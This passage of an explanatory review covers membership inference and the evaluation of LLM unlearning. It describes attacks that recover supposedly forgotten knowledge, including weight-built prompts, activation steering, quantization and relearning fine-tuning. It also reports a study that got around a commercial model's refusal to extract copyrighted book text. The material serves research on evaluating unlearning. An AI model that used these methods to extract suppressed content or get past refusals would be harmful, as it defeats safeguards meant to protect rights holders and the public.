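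The blind result is the baseline for these tests because it shows how well someone could guess without the model. It does not prove that the published attacks got no information from the models. Most of the blind methods used labelled examples from the same test set, an advantage that many attacks lack, and on three of the eight sets they outperformed the attacks by less than one percentage point. Still, nobody can tell from these test sets how much of an attack's success came from the model.

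The same doubt applies to one of the experiments by Knolle and colleagues. They attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models with a single reference model and reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The training images came from one hospital and the non-training images from another, so the attack may have succeeded partly by recognising the hospital. The 200-model experiments do not have this problem, because each model was trained on a random selection of patients.

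### Matched tests of language models

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a fairer test with OLMo 2, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute has published the training data, so the team could check which texts the models had seen. They matched seen and unseen texts by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A blind classifier then did no better than guessing, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 for each type of text.

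On these matched texts, the highest average AUC among 18 attacks was 0.68. Two attacks reached it, including one of the oldest and simplest, which only adjusts the model's confidence for how far a file-compression program can shrink the text. Without matching, the AUC of some attacks changed by up to 0.42. Because the errors went in both directions, a badly matched test can hide a real leak or falsely suggest one. With one collection of mathematical web pages, for example, a plain confidence attack appeared much better than it was, while the compression method appeared much worse.

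The average of 0.68 also hides large differences between types of text. The eight attacks with an overall AUC of at least 0.60 averaged 0.86 on three sets of purpose-written mathematics problems and 0.59 on everything else. Someone who tested only web pages would have greatly underestimated how well an attacker could recognise the mathematics problems.

Most of these attacks don't use reference models, which might explain their modest results. Hayes and colleagues tested this by training more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters and running LiRA. When they trained the target model in a typical way, on the recommended amount of text for its size and with each text shown only once, the AUC still stayed below 0.7. It reached 0.753 for a model that saw each text once but trained on a much smaller collection. Training one model for ten passes over the same data raised the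 AUC from 0.573 to 0.797. For many texts, the attack's verdict was close to random, and retraining the model with the data in a different order could reverse it.

### The OLMo 2 experiment

In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues came closest to playing the membership game with a real language model. They repeated an official training stage of the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The stage covers 50 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words.

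The team assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly research papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The documents in each pair came from the same kind of source and were similar in length and in difficulty for the model. The team picked one from each pair at random and inserted it into the training data in place of some of the official text. The rest of the data and its order stayed the same, so the model AI2 had already released could serve as the comparison.

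The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which both documents were new to the model, and it trained on the inserted one only once. The inserted document's probability per token rose by about 2% relative to its partner's, and it rose more than its partner's in 85.4% of pairs.

The attack compares the target model's confidence in a document with a reference model's. The table shows how the attack's success depended on the choice of reference model.

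| Reference model | AUC | Inserted documents caught at a 1% false positive rate | Pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same training run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |
| A run on the official data in another order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| The public model from before this stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| None (best result of seven methods) | 0.566 | 1.6% | No figure |

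No real attacker would have the reference in the top row. The second is more realistic, but it still requires repeating the training on the developer's exact data, which is possible only for very open models. Most attackers would be limited to the last two.

The bottom row shows why a failed attack is weak evidence that a model has kept nothing. Without a reference, the attacks were about as accurate as guessing, even though the researchers had inserted these documents themselves and could measure the documents' effect. A developer who ran only those attacks might have concluded that the model had retained no trace of the documents. Banaei and colleagues did not try attacks that use a model's internal activations, which might detect more.

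The attack's success also depends on the threshold. A single threshold for all documents has to be high enough to exclude research papers, many of which scored highly even when the team had not inserted them. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the attack identified 52.0% of the StackExchange posts but only 5.5% of the full-length research papers. Averaged over all documents, it identified 16.5%. To set separate thresholds, an attacker needs similar documents that the developer did not use.

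### One document or a whole collection

An AUC of 0.767 does not by itself justify accusing a company of using a particular document. As with the medical records at the start, precision depends on what share of the candidates were in the training data. If 100 of 10,000 candidates were, then at the rates in the top row the attack catches about 4 of them and wrongly flags 99 others, so under 4% of its flags are correct. If half of the candidates were, 79% would be correct.

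Evidence about a whole collection is much stronger, because differences between individual documents tend to average out. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the average difference within a pair was 0.71 times its standard deviation. To detect such a difference 80% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a standard one-sided test needs about this many pairs:

n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.71)² ≈ 12.3

That rounds up to 13 pairs. When Banaei and colleagues repeatedly drew that many at random from their results, the test detected the training in 81% of draws. A publisher may therefore be able to show that a company trained on its archive, even if it can't prove that any particular article was used.

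The publisher would also need comparable articles that the company did not use. About 90% of the text inserted in the experiment came from research papers, and the model became better at predicting research papers in general. Papers that the team never inserted became about 4% more probable per token, while inserting a paper added only another 2%. An investigator who compared 13 papers that were never inserted with StackExchange posts would wrongly conclude more than 99.9% of the time that the model had trained on the papers. Testing more papers would not help, because they all share the same bias.

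### Repetition, forgetting and further training

Documents that appear several times in the training data are much easier to detect. For research papers, the average effect grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies. The share of training documents detected at a 1% false positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight. These rates are rough, because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies above one. Even with 79% detected, if only 1% of the candidates had been in the training data, fewer than half of the flagged documents would have been in it.

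The trace of a document fades as training continues. Documents inserted early in the stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. They were still about as easy to detect as documents inserted late, because the model makes larger adjustments early in the stage, so those documents left a stronger initial trace. A developer therefore cannot assume that data used earlier in training is safer.

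Developers usually train a language model further before releasing it as a chatbot, so that it follows instructions and gives better answers. Banaei and colleagues applied AI2's full procedure for this further training to both their model and the comparison model. The average effect of insertion fell by only 11%, and the AUC fell from 0.767 to 0.697, but the share of documents caught at a 1% false positive rate rose slightly, from 3.8% to 4.7%. StackExchange posts became much harder to recognise (their AUC fell from 0.962 to 0.745), while full-length research papers became slightly easier.

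The experiment covers one fairly small model and one stage of its training, so the exact figures may not apply to the largest commercial models. But it shows that developers cannot rely on ordinary further training to erase a document. A developer who has promised to erase one needs a method designed for that purpose, and a negative result from a weak membership test would be poor evidence that the method worked.

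## Testing whether an unlearned model still holds what it was made to forget

If a language model refuses a request for a text or answers wrongly, that is only weak evidence that the text is gone. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) showed this with four commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet at first refused to supply text from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, but once the team got around its safeguards, they extracted 95.8% of the book almost word for word. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 did not refuse, and the team extracted 76.8% and 70.3% of the book from them. GPT-4.1 stopped after the first chapter, at 4.0%.

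The team counted only long matching passages, because a model that had never seen the book would be very unlikely to produce them by chance. Most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. They do not claim to have extracted as much as possible, so a low percentage does not show that the model held little of the book.

Nobody had tried to make these models forget the books, but a developer who tries to make a model forget something and then tests it by asking questions can be misled in the same way.

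### Suppression and removal

Suppression stops information from appearing in a model's outputs, while removal takes it out of the model. Exact unlearning by retraining always removes the information, but doing this for every request costs too much with a large language model, so developers use approximate methods that adjust the existing weights. These may remove the information, only suppress it, or, as Shankar and colleagues describe in their survey, weaken the model's internal representation of it without erasing it. None of the methods they reviewed, up to mid-2026, matched retraining.

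An unlearning method can score very well on the usual benchmarks without removing anything. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) describes one that beat the strongest earlier methods by 6% to 9% on three benchmarks. It leaves the original weights untouched and puts all its changes in adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to the model. Anyone who has the files can switch the adapters off and get the original model back. The paper presents this as a convenience because it lets a developer undo a mistake. A developer could prevent this recovery by merging the adapters into the weights before release, but the benchmark scores would be the same either way.

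Suppression may be enough if a company keeps its model's weights private and promises only that ordinary users of its chatbot won't see a former customer's address. If the company publishes the weights, it has to show that the address has been removed from the model.

### Three unlearning methods

Most approximate methods adjust the weights to minimise a sum of two terms:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

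The first term penalises the model for what it still does with the forget set, the second penalises it for losing what it should keep, and α sets their relative weight.

Gradient ascent reverses the objective of ordinary training. It lowers the probability π(x) that the model gives to texts x in the forget set, by minimising the average of log π(x). Since log π(x) has no lower limit, the method has no natural stopping point and can continue until the model is ruined. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, ran it without a retain term on a model trained on the Harry Potter novels. The model then scored zero both on questions about the novels and on questions about the material it was meant to keep. Gradient ascent also does not retrace the steps of the original training. According to Shankar and colleagues, it takes the model down a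 new path that leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, slows down as it succeeds. It compares the current probability of a text with the probability under the original model, r = π(x) / π_original(x), and minimises the average of

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where β is a setting that controls how soon the slowdown begins. This loss can't fall below zero. At each step, NPO pushes on the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the push by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, that factor is 1 at the start and about 0.02 once the text has become a hundred times less probable. NPO therefore does less damage, but it also nearly stops once the text is improbable, whatever the weights still contain.

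Representation misdirection, or RMU, works on activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer on the way from prompt to answer. It minimises

‖h(t) − c·u‖² on the forget set + α · ‖h(t) − h_original(t)‖² on the retain set

where h(t) is the activation for token t at a chosen layer, u is a random direction and c is a scaling factor. When a prompt touches the forbidden subject, the activations turn into noise that later layers can't use. On other subjects they stay as they were. Nothing in this objective requires the facts themselves to leave the weights.

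### Tests that need only prompts

The weakest attacker can only ask the model questions, but that can be enough. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier studies in which testers recovered supposedly forgotten information by rewording a question or translating it into another language. A developer who tests only the questions used for unlearning will miss this.

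More elaborate prompting often fails to recover what a model was made to forget. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) reports tests of five unlearning methods on two open models. The tests used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that stands in for dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Showing the model other solved questions first, or having another program try to overcome its resistance over a long conversation, usually recovered nothing. The clearest exception was the model Zephyr-7B after unlearning with a method called ELM. Its score on the biology questions rose from 26.6% to 54.1% after the conversation attack, and to 55.8% after it was shown solved questions from ordinary biology courses. Before unlearning, the model scored 65.9%.

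### Tests that use the weights

An attacker with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make the right answer more likely, and use them to build a prompt that no person would think of. Diamant and colleagues compared this attack with those that need only prompts. The table gives the share of biology questions that Llama-3-8B answered correctly after each unlearning method. The last column covers 100 safe questions on closely related topics, which the model should still be able to answer.

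| Method | Asked directly | Best result from solved questions or conversation attacks | Prompt built with the weights | Safe related questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | – | – | 100% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 24.8% | 62.5% | 38% |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | 26.1% | 24.7% | 60.1% | 29% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 26.5% | 54.2% | 36% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 39.1% | 49.1% | 48% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 25.7% | 28.1% | 26% |

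A tester without access to the weights would probably have concluded that every model except the one unlearned with ELM had forgotten the material, since the other four scored little better than guessing. The ELM model's score rose to 39.1% when it was given solved questions from ordinary biology courses before the test questions. A tester with the weights would also have recovered most of the score lost by the models unlearned with OrthoGrad and SimNPO.

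RMU held up, but it badly hurt the model's performance elsewhere. The model's score on the safe questions fell to 26%, about what guessing would give, and its score on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects, fell from 60% to 40%. The drop on the safe questions looks worse because they were probably rather easy. Another AI model wrote them, and the original Llama got every one right.

RMU's resistance may also reflect how well the testers carried out the attack. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) developed this version of the attack in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, after others reported that the standard version did not work on RMU. Łucki's team and Diamant's team both used it on the same published copy of Zephyr-7B, which RMU's developers had unlearned. Łucki's team raised the model's biology score to 53.9%, but Diamant's team raised it only to 36.4%.

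Łucki and colleagues then attacked the model's activations and weights directly. For comparison, they trained a copy of Zephyr-7B to refuse questions about dangerous biology. The original Zephyr-7B answered 64.4% of the questions correctly.

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Prompt built with the weights | 53.9% | 46.0% | 49.0% |
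| Reading the activations | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Changing the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Deleting selected weights | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Further training on five forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |

The team read the activations by converting those at each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. This recovered almost nothing from RMU, so someone who ran only this test might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But when the team worked out how RMU had shifted the activations at each layer and cancelled that shift while the model was running, the score returned to its original level. They had not changed any weights, so the weights must still have held what the model needed to answer. Deleting 0.9% of the weights also restored much of the score.

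On this evidence, RMU was no harder to undo than refusal training, which nobody claims removes knowledge from a model. NPO was somewhat harder to undo, but every attack raised the model's score well above chance.

### Compressing the weights

Developers often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Quantization does this by rounding each weight to one of a small number of values, 256 with 8 bits or 16 with 4 bits. A developer can quantize a model without knowing that it went through unlearning.

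Zhang and colleagues explain why rounding can bring information back. Retain terms and cautious settings keep the changes to the weights small, so an original weight and its edited version may round to the same value. Suppose the largest weight in a block is 200. The spacing between allowed values is then 200/2³ = 25 with 4 bits, and 200/2⁷ ≈ 1.56 with 8 bits. If unlearning changes a weight from 60 to 55, compression gives:

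| | Original weight | Edited weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 60 | 55 |
| 8-bit | 59.4 | 54.7 |
| 4-bit | 50 | 50 |

The edit survives at 8 bits but disappears at 4 bits. Other edits of the same size can grow instead. A change from 65 to 60, for example, crosses a rounding boundary, so 4-bit compression turns it into a change from 75 to 50. If the weights are spread evenly, an edit of 5 disappears about four times in five and grows to 25 the rest of the time. Because rounding undoes most small edits but magnifies a few, its overall effect is hard to predict without a test.

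In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models unlearned with a retain term kept 21% of the forgotten knowledge on average before 4-bit compression and 83% after it. Compression to 8 bits made little difference. They also had the right comparison case, a model trained without the forget set. One of their measures scores how closely a model can continue passages from the Harry Potter novels, with 100 for an exact copy:

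| Model | Before compression | After 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned with NPO and a retain term | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | 13.6 |

Compression did not help the model that had never seen the novels, so the score of 66.0 came from what the unlearned model still held. A model never trained on the novels would score about 14, so the unlearned model's 0.4 before compression suggests that unlearning had trained it to avoid the text. The recovery was smaller on questions about the plot and characters. After compression, the models unlearned with a retain term scored between 32 and 35, compared with 37 for the original model and 24 for the model trained without the novels.

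A follow-up two years later found a weaker effect, though its title and summary suggest otherwise. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested unlearning on facts about invented authors, with the unlearning changes kept in adapters. When they simulated 4-bit rounding, accuracy on the forgotten facts rose from 2.8% to 26.2% for gradient ascent, and from 0.8% to 15.1% for a version with a retain term. They then merged the adapters into the model and compressed it with standard software, as a developer might, and accuracy after gradient ascent fell from 7.0% to 1.4%. Real 8-bit compression raised it slightly, to 11.0%.

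The simulation also looks unreliable. Every model scored exactly zero on the facts it was meant to forget after simulated 8-bit rounding, which Khan and Sohel take as proof that 8-bit compression is harmless. But their NPO model had not forgotten much before rounding. It answered 63.6% of the questions then, and 61.3% after the much coarser 4-bit rounding. The drop to zero at 8 bits suggests that the simulated rounding broke the models or that the measurement was faulty.

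Informal replications on small open models have varied just as much, from almost no recovery to about two-thirds of the original model's confidence in the forgotten answers. The effect depends on the unlearning method, the model and the compression software. The test takes few resources, so a developer can run it on every compressed version it plans to release, though others will make their own versions if it publishes the weights.

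### Brief further training

In a relearning attack, the attacker trains the unlearned model a little more and checks whether the forgotten information returns. The attacker needs either the model's weights or access to a service that fine-tunes the model for customers.

Five examples from the forget set were enough to raise RMU's score from 29.9% to 62.4% in the tests by Łucki and colleagues, which is 94% of the way back to the original 64.4%. Those examples came from the very material that the model was meant to lose, so part of the gain could in principle be new learning. The team therefore repeated the attack with ten examples from the retain set, which by design did not overlap with it. RMU still reached 61.6% and NPO 52.7%. With 1,000 such examples, both recovered completely. (How to tell whether an attack has revived knowledge or taught it afresh is a question for the next section.)

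The retain set still covered general biology, and other teams have asked how distant the training text can be from the forgotten material and still bring it back. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) took a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel and trained it on general facts about the characters. The model then produced the passage word for word, although the new training text did not contain it. They called the attack "benign relearning" because the training text looks harmless.

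Yoon and colleagues traced most of the apparent advantage of on-topic text to two flaws in a later benchmark, which had seemed to confirm that such text helps a model recover what it was made to forget. The benchmark's sets of on-topic text were larger, so the models trained on them for longer. It also measured recovery at one fixed point, although recovery rises and falls during training. When the team gave every set the same number of training steps and took the best result from each, most of the advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum", the mock Latin that designers use as filler, restored about as much as text about Harry Potter did.

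Yoon and colleagues propose that the form of the sentences used in further training matters more than their topic for bringing back forgotten information. To test this, they made a model forget the full names of some invented authors, then trained it further on one of two sets of questions. The first set asked for other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The second asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions. After unlearning with one round of gradient ascent, training on the first set brought back no names, while training on the second brought them back after a few steps. The second set did not contain the missing names, so the model must have kept them.

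Customising an unlearned model could undo the unlearning by accident, even with ordinary training data. In one of Khan and Sohel's tests, 50 training steps on general instructions raised a model's accuracy on facts it had unlearned through gradient ascent from 2.8% to 43.6%. That was a bigger recovery than any they got from compression.

### Defences against relearning

Several teams have tried to build unlearning methods that withstand these attacks. The simplest proposal, from Yoon and colleagues, is to rewrite the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning, so that no single form can trigger the rest. They report less recovery, faster forgetting and less damage to other knowledge.

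Other defences build in resistance to the attack during unlearning. Tian and Zhou's *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation* describes a method that finds the parts of the model most involved in producing harmful answers and disturbs them during unlearning, so that the result does not depend on one fragile change. The method held up better than RMU, NPO and refusal training, but the attack used at most a few dozen examples. In the earlier tests, NPO also held up fairly well against ten examples, but 1,000 examples undid it completely.

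Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, used a harder test. They made a model forget a set of facts, retrained it on 80% of them, and measured how many of the other 20% came back. They chose the two groups to have as little in common as possible, so that learning one would not reveal the other. When RMU was the unlearning method, retraining raised accuracy on cybersecurity questions from 28.7% to 54.6%, compared with 57.6% before unlearning.

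The team traced this weakness to where unlearning makes its changes. A model's activations vary a great deal in a few directions and only slightly in thousands of others. Standard methods mostly alter the few dominant directions, which further training quickly restores. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that an attacker reverses in a given direction is about

1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

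where σ² is the variance in that direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time the attacker has reversed 99% of the change in the first, only about 4.5% of the change in the second is gone. Xiao and colleagues therefore make their changes in the minor directions.

This helped little on its own, and RMU's accuracy still rose to 53.9%. It worked much better with CIR, a 2025 technique by Sondej and Yang that removes the dominant directions from each update to the weights. The attack raised the best combination's accuracy from 25.9% to only 31.6%, regaining 18% of the lost accuracy, compared with 90% for plain RMU. The best combination scored 64.7% on MMLU, compared with 65.1% for the original model.

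This is the strongest result so far, but the designers ran the attack on their own defence. An attacker who trained a hundred times longer would, by their formula, reverse the minor changes too. Xiao and colleagues argue that this would fail in practice because the training signals in those directions tend to cancel out. However, their argument depends on the same simplified model.

The MMLU score is also a weak check for side effects. When Diamant and colleagues tested RMU on Zephyr-7B, the model's MMLU score fell by only one percentage point, but its score on safe biology questions close to the forbidden topics fell from 98% to 47%. Other defences have gained robustness by doing similar damage. Khan and Sohel's method kept accuracy on the forgotten facts below 5% at every level of compression, but accuracy on the facts it was supposed to keep was also only 4.5%, compared with about 52%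 under gradient ascent. A developer who wants to rely on the method by Xiao and colleagues should first have someone else attack it with much longer training, and check how it affects harmless knowledge close to the forgotten topics.

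## Telling recovered knowledge from knowledge the test put in

When an unlearned model answers correctly after an attack, it may have kept the information or learned it from the attack. Further training teaches a model new things, and a long prompt can contain hints. If the test supplied the knowledge counted as recovered, the result is due to information injection.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that published attacks have not ruled this out. Their argument has three premises:

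1. An attack can put information into a model.
2. The result depends on the format of the questions.
3. In common benchmarks, a model can get better at questions about the forget set by training on the retain set alone.

If these are true, a high score after an attack doesn't prove that unlearning failed.

### How much a prompt can carry

For the first premise, Feng and colleagues examined the attack in which Łucki and colleagues used the weights to build a 100-token prompt, which raised one unlearned model's biology score to 53.9%. They asked whether the prompt could have contained the answers. Choosing one of four options takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The test has about 1,300 questions, and the model got about 55% of them right, so those answers amount to

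1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

The model has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so the prompt can carry up to

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The prompt was therefore long enough to hold every answer the model got right. A shorter prompt could also have been enough, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the answers right. By a standard formula from information theory, raising the score on four-option questions from 25% to 55% takes only about 0.29 bits per question, or roughly 380 bits in total.

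But this calculation shows only what a prompt could contain. Łucki and colleagues tuned their prompt on fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits, and the tuning never used the answers to the rest. The tuning also pushed the unlearned model's activations towards those of the original model, which knew the material, so a little more information could have leaked that way. But the activations for a handful of questions seem unlikely to reveal the answers to more than a thousand others. The unlearned model would also have had to decode those answers from 100 tokens and match each one to its question without being trained to do so.

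Feng and colleagues support the calculation with an experiment on a small Llama model that had not undergone unlearning. It scored 39.9% on the biology questions. They trained a copy of the model on those questions until it overfitted, then used seven of the questions to tune a prompt on the copy. When they gave this prompt to the original model, its score rose to 53.8%.

A tuned prompt can thus add 14 percentage points to the score of a model in which unlearning has hidden nothing. Anyone who attacks an unlearned model should therefore compare it with the original model under the same attack, not with an unattacked model. But the experiment doesn't show that the prompt carried answers, because the model had never lost its knowledge of biology and the prompt may only have helped it use that knowledge. Injection was also more likely here than in the attack by Łucki and colleagues, because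 the copy had trained on the test questions. Training the copy on deliberately wrong answers would have been more informative. If a prompt tuned on that copy had led the original model to give the same wrong answers, that would have shown that the prompt carried them.

Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state how much information an attack could inject and keep it within a fixed limit. They also suggest a test that leaves little room for the answer in the prompt. The tester looks for the shortest prompt that makes the model write a given text, then divides the text's length by the prompt's. On the biology questions, the median ratio was 2.5 for the original Zephyr-7B, 1.58 after unlearning with NPO and 1.25 after RMU. A ratio well above 1 suggests the model supplied most of the text. But a short prompt may also be enough if the text is easy to predict, so this test too needs a comparison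 with a model that never saw the material.

### Multiple-choice artefacts

The second premise has better support. A tester can score a multiple-choice question by checking which letter the model gives the highest probability, or by having the model write out an answer. Feng and colleagues found that the prompt attack reached 53.9% when they scored letters but only 26.3% when they checked written answers. Part of that gap may arise because writing an answer is harder for any model. Their results for further training are stronger evidence, because they compared the unlearned models with the original in each format. The unlearned models mostly returned to the original's level when scored by letter, but not when scored by the probability of each answer's text. Models unlearned with NPO fell furthest short on that second measure.

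The test format even changed which unlearning method looked better. When Feng and colleagues searched for short prompts that would make a model write out the right answer, they succeeded less often with the RMU model than with the original, but more often with the NPO model than with the original. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, both methods appeared to have achieved little. They therefore want testers to report results for several formats side by side.

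It is also hard to say what an ignorant model should score on a multiple-choice test. Random guessing gives 25%, but the options in WMDP, a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, often reveal the answer. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues gave three language models the options without the questions, and the models still scored between 50% and 55%. The three models had 405 correct answers in common, out of 1,273 questions.

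O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on text filtered to remove material on dangerous biology. Those models scored about 40% on the full test and 34% to 35% without the 405 easy questions. Some relevant text may have slipped through the filter, so a model with no knowledge of the subject might score slightly below 40%. Still, an unlearned model that scores 25% is doing worse than a model trained on very little about the subject, and an attack that raises its score to 40% may have restored only its test-taking skill. This could explain the rise from 33.2% to 39.1% that Diamant and colleagues got from the model unlearned with ELM. The 62.4% that the model unlearned with RMU reached after training on five examples is too high to explain this way.

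Reading what a model writes can help separate knowledge from test-taking skill. In a small project in 2026, a researcher attacked the activations of two unlearned Llama models and classified the text they produced when their answers changed. Only 40% of one model's newly correct answers and 47% of the other's came with reasoning that supported them. The rest came with reasoning that contradicted the answer, made no sense or was irrelevant.

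Much of the bad reasoning came from damage that unlearning had done to the models, so it does not show that most of the recovery was false. In the project's control, which used questions that the same two models had answered correctly both before and after the attack, only 63% and 60% of the answers had sound reasoning. The remaining gap of 13 to 23 percentage points is uncertain because the samples were small.

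### Learning about one author from another

For the third premise, Feng and colleagues used TOFU, a popular benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. They turned it into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and trained the model Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 came out before these authors were invented, so it could not have known anything about them. Training on questions about some authors significantly improved the model's accuracy on questions about others, even though it should not have helped with those.

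The questions must share some pattern that helps a model choose the right option, such as the way the right answers are worded. If a tester trains an unlearned model on the retain set and its score on the forget set rises, the higher score may only measure how well the model learned that pattern.

This objection applies mainly to multiple-choice tests. A pattern may help a model choose among four options, but it can't supply an invented author's full name, so it can't explain the names that Yoon and colleagues recovered.

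### Attacking a model that never had the data

An experiment can usually show whether an attack recovered knowledge or supplied it, which argument alone rarely can. The tester runs the same attack on the unlearned model and on the comparison case, a model trained without the information. If the attack supplies the information, both models should learn it at about the same speed, so an unlearned model that learns it much faster must have kept something. The test compares speed because almost any model will learn a fact if trained on it for long enough.

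In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) ran this control on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using TOFU's invented authors. The table shows how much of the forgotten answers each model could reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Before the attack | After training on retained data | After training on retained and forgotten data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the forget set | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
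| Unlearned with gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| Unlearned with NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| Unlearned with RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

Even with forgotten data included, the attack taught the comparison model almost nothing, so nearly all of the recovery in the other three models came from knowledge they had kept. Retained data alone made no difference to the comparison model, so the pattern that helped Phi-1.5 with multiple-choice questions evidently doesn't help a model reproduce the answers. With a model three times the size, retained data raised RMU's score to only 0.123, against 0.071 for the comparison model, but adding forgotten data raised it to 0.755. A tester who used only retained data would have missed most of what that model still held.

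Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, experimented on image classifiers because these are easy to retrain. They trained a network on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, then used various methods to make it forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. Several methods cut its accuracy on those pictures to around 50%. When the team trained the unlearned networks a little more, using only the other training photographs, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%. A network trained without the 500 pictures also recognised just under half of them, but the same further training left its accuracy almost unchanged.

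When the team added 100 of the forgotten aeroplanes to the further training, the comparison network also got slightly better at recognising the others. Without that comparison, a tester would have counted this real learning as recovery.

Siddiqui and colleagues found this contrast only for unusual pictures. A good classifier recognises a typical picture of an aeroplane whether or not it was trained on that picture, so there is nothing to forget or recover. Tests of language models should likewise use facts that a model could not infer from the rest of its training data.

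### When the comparison model recovers too

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, show that a recovery score can be badly misleading without a control. They tested networks that had unlearned a whole class of pictures, such as cats. Their attack, which uses no pictures, feeds random numbers into the network's last layer and finds those that the layer is least sure how to classify. It then labels them as the missing class and retrains the layer on them.

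After this attack, networks that had never been trained on the missing class recognised 33% of its pictures on average in a ten-class test, and 47% in a hundred-class test. A network that has learned to tell dogs from horses has also learned much of what it needs to tell cats from both, so it only has to attach a label to the pictures that don't fit any other class.

Networks unlearned with a method called SCRUB also reached 33% in the ten-class test, so the attack recovered no more than it would have from a network without the data. Networks unlearned with another method, Bad Teacher, reached 96%, which is strong evidence that they had kept the class. But the ten-class result doesn't show that SCRUB works in general. Networks unlearned with it reached 75% in the hundred-class test, well above the control, and SCRUB was one of the methods that failed the aeroplane test.

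An unlearned model can also recover less than the comparison model. *UNO* (2025) reports that after a short relearning attack, image generators that had unlearned one handwritten digit produced fewer examples of it than a generator that had never seen it. But generators that had unlearned an attribute of faces recovered more than the comparison model. If a model relearns something less readily than one that never saw it, unlearning has not returned it to the state it would have been in without the data. The model may be suppressing the information effectively, or unlearning may have damaged its ability to learn.

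A damaged model can easily be mistaken for one that has successfully unlearned. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a relearning attack raised RMU's accuracy on the forgotten material by 27 percentage points, while models whose general behaviour had collapsed recovered little. A collapsed model can't answer questions about anything, so its failure to answer the forbidden ones doesn't show whether its weights still contain that knowledge.

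In the 2026 project, training on school mathematics problems raised one badly damaged model's biology score from 26% to 54%, but its score on MMLU, the general exam, also rose, from 25% to 55%. Much of the biology gain may therefore have come from repairing the model. Testers should measure a general score before and after each attack, for both the unlearned model and the comparison model.

A developer who can't afford to retrain a large language model as a control can invent facts in matched pairs, much like the document pairs in the OLMo 2 experiment. The developer trains the model on one fact from each pair, chosen at random, unlearns those facts, and then checks whether an attack brings them back faster than it teaches the model the other fact in each pair. This tests the unlearning method on invented facts, not on the information the developer wants to remove. Facts that a model learned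 in one short stage may also be easier to erase than facts that appeared thousands of times in its training data.

### Benchmarks that flatter unlearning

Information injection makes unlearning look less effective than it is, but benchmarks have more often exaggerated its effectiveness. *Position* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 72 papers on unlearning from 2024. In 82% of them, the evaluation used one set of questions about the forgotten material and another about the retained material. A method can do well on such a benchmark just by telling the two sets apart.

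To demonstrate this, Thaker and colleagues "solved" TOFU without changing the model's weights. They used a filter that searches each question and answer for the name of a forgotten author and, if it finds one, replies that it can't answer. The filter correctly handled at least 99.7% of the questions about forgotten authors and all of the questions about other authors.

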